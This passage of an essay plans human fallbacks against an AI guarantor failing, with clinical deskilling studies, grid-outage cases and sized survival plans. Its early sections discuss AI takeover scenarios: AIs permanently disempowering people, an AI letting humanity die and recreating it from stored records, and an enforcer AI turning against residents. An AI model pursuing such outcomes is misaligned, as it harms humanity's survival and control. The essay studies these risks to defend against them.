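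*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, predicts outcomes like Greenblatt's milder ones. AIs that cared slightly about people could keep them comfortable using few of their resources, but people would never regain power. One reader called this a "very fragile equilibrium", because people would die out if they became a little less valuable to the AIs. Another repeated an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that leaving the Earth enough sunlight would take about the same share of an AI's resources as a couple of dollars takes of a billionaire's wealth, yet billionaires don't give everyone a couple of dollars. A third replied that people do spend money on preserving endangered species, and that a similar share of an AI's resources would be enough to preserve humanity.

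The discussion also mentions that an AI that wanted to use even fewer resources could keep only genetic data and cultural records, let everyone die, and recreate humanity when it was convenient. A guarantee would have to rule this out, because for a time no humans would be alive.

People in Greenblatt's shelter would count as survivors in his estimate, but they would survive only in name, because they would depend on the AI for everything. If, as his figures suggest, preserving the whole Earth would take less than a billionth of the available resources, a guarantor with any serious commitment to humanity could leave people farmland, rivers and breathable air. A guarantor that chose the shelter anyway would probably not devote much to a fallback either.

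### Zones without AI

Independence has its own dangers, because people who can run their own laboratories can also make weapons. A self-reliant population with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wiping itself out with an engineered disease would be no safer than the shelter with its failing machinery.

A proposal to let people live without AI may still depend on AI. The online essay *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* discusses what to require if an AI ever improves itself very quickly, which some writers call "fooming". It proposes that everyone alive should be able to move to a galaxy where artificial general intelligence (AGI) is banned forever. The only exception would be the AI that enforces the ban, which would probably have to remain more capable than the residents for as long as the ban lasted.

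The enforcer would do little else. It would not step in even if residents were about to kill themselves with engineered diseases. The essay suggests variations, such as a ban lasting only 100 or 1,000 years, or an AI that also prevents unwanted deaths, but warns that each extra task would move people further from the life they would have had without AI.

This zone would do well on the switch-off test. If the enforcer stopped, people would still have air, food and water, and would probably have years before anyone built a dangerous AI. But the zone would be much less safe if the enforcer changed its purpose, since people could hardly resist something designed to stay ahead of them.

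A guarantor could use the same division of labour on Earth. AI could watch for engineered diseases and other weapons while people kept control of their food and water. This would make people safer only if the AI removed more risk than it added. If it cut the annual chance of a fatal engineered disease from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, but had a 1 in 500 chance each year of turning against everyone, people would be better off without it.

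### Skills that people stop using

A fallback also depends on people who can still do the work. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, futurist Jamais Cascio says resilience requires people to know how a system works and how it might fail. There is some early evidence from medicine on whether working with AI erodes that knowledge.

In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI, some before they began using it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. HMP Global Learning Network gives an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for this fall.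 According to Rogelberg (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else, such as the patients or the workload, could have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the wider evidence and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

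A later trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a growth at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
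| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

*Share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.*

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last stages in either group. They could not rule out a fall of up to 24% in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study, also calls that study's result reassuring.

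AI assistance may weaken some skills, but the evidence is mixed and concerns a much milder dependence than the city's. The doctors still did colonoscopies themselves, and had all learned to do them without AI. If AI ran a waterworks for 60 years, hardly anyone alive would have worked there. The Greenland Inuit who forgot how to make kayaks are probably a closer comparison.

People can also fail to use a skill in an emergency if they seldom practise it, so a fallback they have only read about may not help when they have minutes to act. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilots put it into a stall and did not recover. It hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators recommended more training in flying by hand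 at high altitude.

### What happens in large outages

AI seems to run little critical infrastructure on its own so far, though there appears to be no reliable worldwide figure. Power grids rely heavily on automation, but much of it is simpler than AI, such as relays that disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second. Operators use AI mainly to forecast demand, spot faults and plan maintenance. One exception is the AI system that Google put in direct control of cooling at some of its data centres in 2018, with engineers able to take over.

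Past outages therefore say more about computers and power grids than about AI, but they show what makes recovery possible:

- In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours.
- In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it in under 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines one at a time, and some airlines took days to recover.
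- In April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Engineers restarted the grid with hydroelectric plants and electricity from France and Morocco, and restored nearly all supplies by the next morning.

The Ukrainian engineers could recover quickly because their grid still had manual switches. The CrowdStrike outage lasted much longer than the software fault that caused it, so a guarantor should measure recovery time until people have water again, rather than until the software is fixed. The Spanish engineers had help from neighbouring countries, which would not be available if the city held the last people on Earth.

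Governments already require some electricity companies to prepare for a complete shutdown. By the end of 2026, Britain's grid operator must be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours, and all demand within five days. American grid operators must keep a restart plan and, at least every three years, test the power stations they would use to restart the grid. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States and several other countries advised companies that use AI in industrial control systems to have people oversee the AI and to plan for it to fail.

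These are useful models because they set a time limit and require tests. But they assume that engineers, fuel and spare parts will still be available, and they don't require anyone to show that people could live without the system for years.

### A minimum fallback for each population

The shelter needs controls that its residents can reach and work by hand. A job that someone must do day and night takes about five people, allowing for sleep, illness and time off. If running the air, water, power and farms by hand took ten such jobs, 50 of the shelter's roughly 330 adults could cover them. Those 50 would have to run the systems by hand for part of every month, because watching the AI do the work would not prepare them.

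They also need time for repairs. At about 5 kg of food, water and oxygen per person a day, 76 days of stores would weigh 190 tonnes, not counting the chemicals for removing carbon dioxide from the air. These stores would cover breakdowns that take ten days to repair on average, but not permanent breakdowns, which are the shelter's main danger.

Residents of an AI-run shelter need somewhere else to live if a breakdown would otherwise kill them. This could be farmland outside, with tools and seed ready, or another community that has agreed to take them in. They also need a door they can open without the AI's permission. If the annual risk of a fatal breakdown were 1 in 1,000, surviving nine out of ten of those breakdowns would cut the risk to 1 in 10,000 and raise the residents' chance of lasting 1,000 years from 37% to about 90%. If nobody can live outside, the shelter has no real fallback,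 and a guarantor should not make it humanity's only home.

The city's most urgent need is water. Aid agencies plan for at least 15 litres per person a day in emergencies, and for no more than 500 people to each hand pump. A million people would therefore need at least 15,000 cubic metres a day, and at least 2,000 hand pumps unless the water could flow downhill to them from a reservoir. They would also need latrines, because sewers stop working without water.

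Food is a slower but larger problem. The city should store 500,000 tonnes of grain, half to last until the first harvest and half in case that harvest failed. At $300 a tonne, this two-year supply would cost $150 million. The 200,000 hectares of farmland would extend about 25 km in every direction if they surrounded the city. Most residents would never have farmed, so perhaps 10,000 people should farm without AI all the time. If each took on five apprentices after a shutdown, the city would have 60,000 farmers, though it might well need several times as many.

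The ten communities need the least new equipment. Besides its own farms and blacksmiths, each should have wells that work without electricity, a store of seed, and about 2,500 tonnes of grain, enough for a year. AI could still diagnose illnesses and teach.

The main risk is that survivors would gradually let their arrangements for living without AI lapse because the AI worked so well. Each of the ten communities could switch off its AI for two weeks a year, at a different time from the others, so that the other nine could help if something went wrong. A two-week shutdown would test whether the pumps worked without AI but not whether people could bring in a harvest, so some farms should go without AI all year. Hospitals could practise on simulated patients to avoid putting real ones at risk.

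These fallbacks would keep the population alive, but not everyone in it. People with type 1 diabetes would die soon after the insulin ran out, even if they had plenty to eat. A guarantor that had promised to protect everyone now alive would need a fallback for them too. That fallback can be simpler than a modern drug factory. In Shanghai during the Second World War, Eva Saxl, who had diabetes, and her husband used a medical textbook and a borrowed laboratory to make insulin from the pancreases of water buffalo. The insulin kept her and many other people in the city alive.
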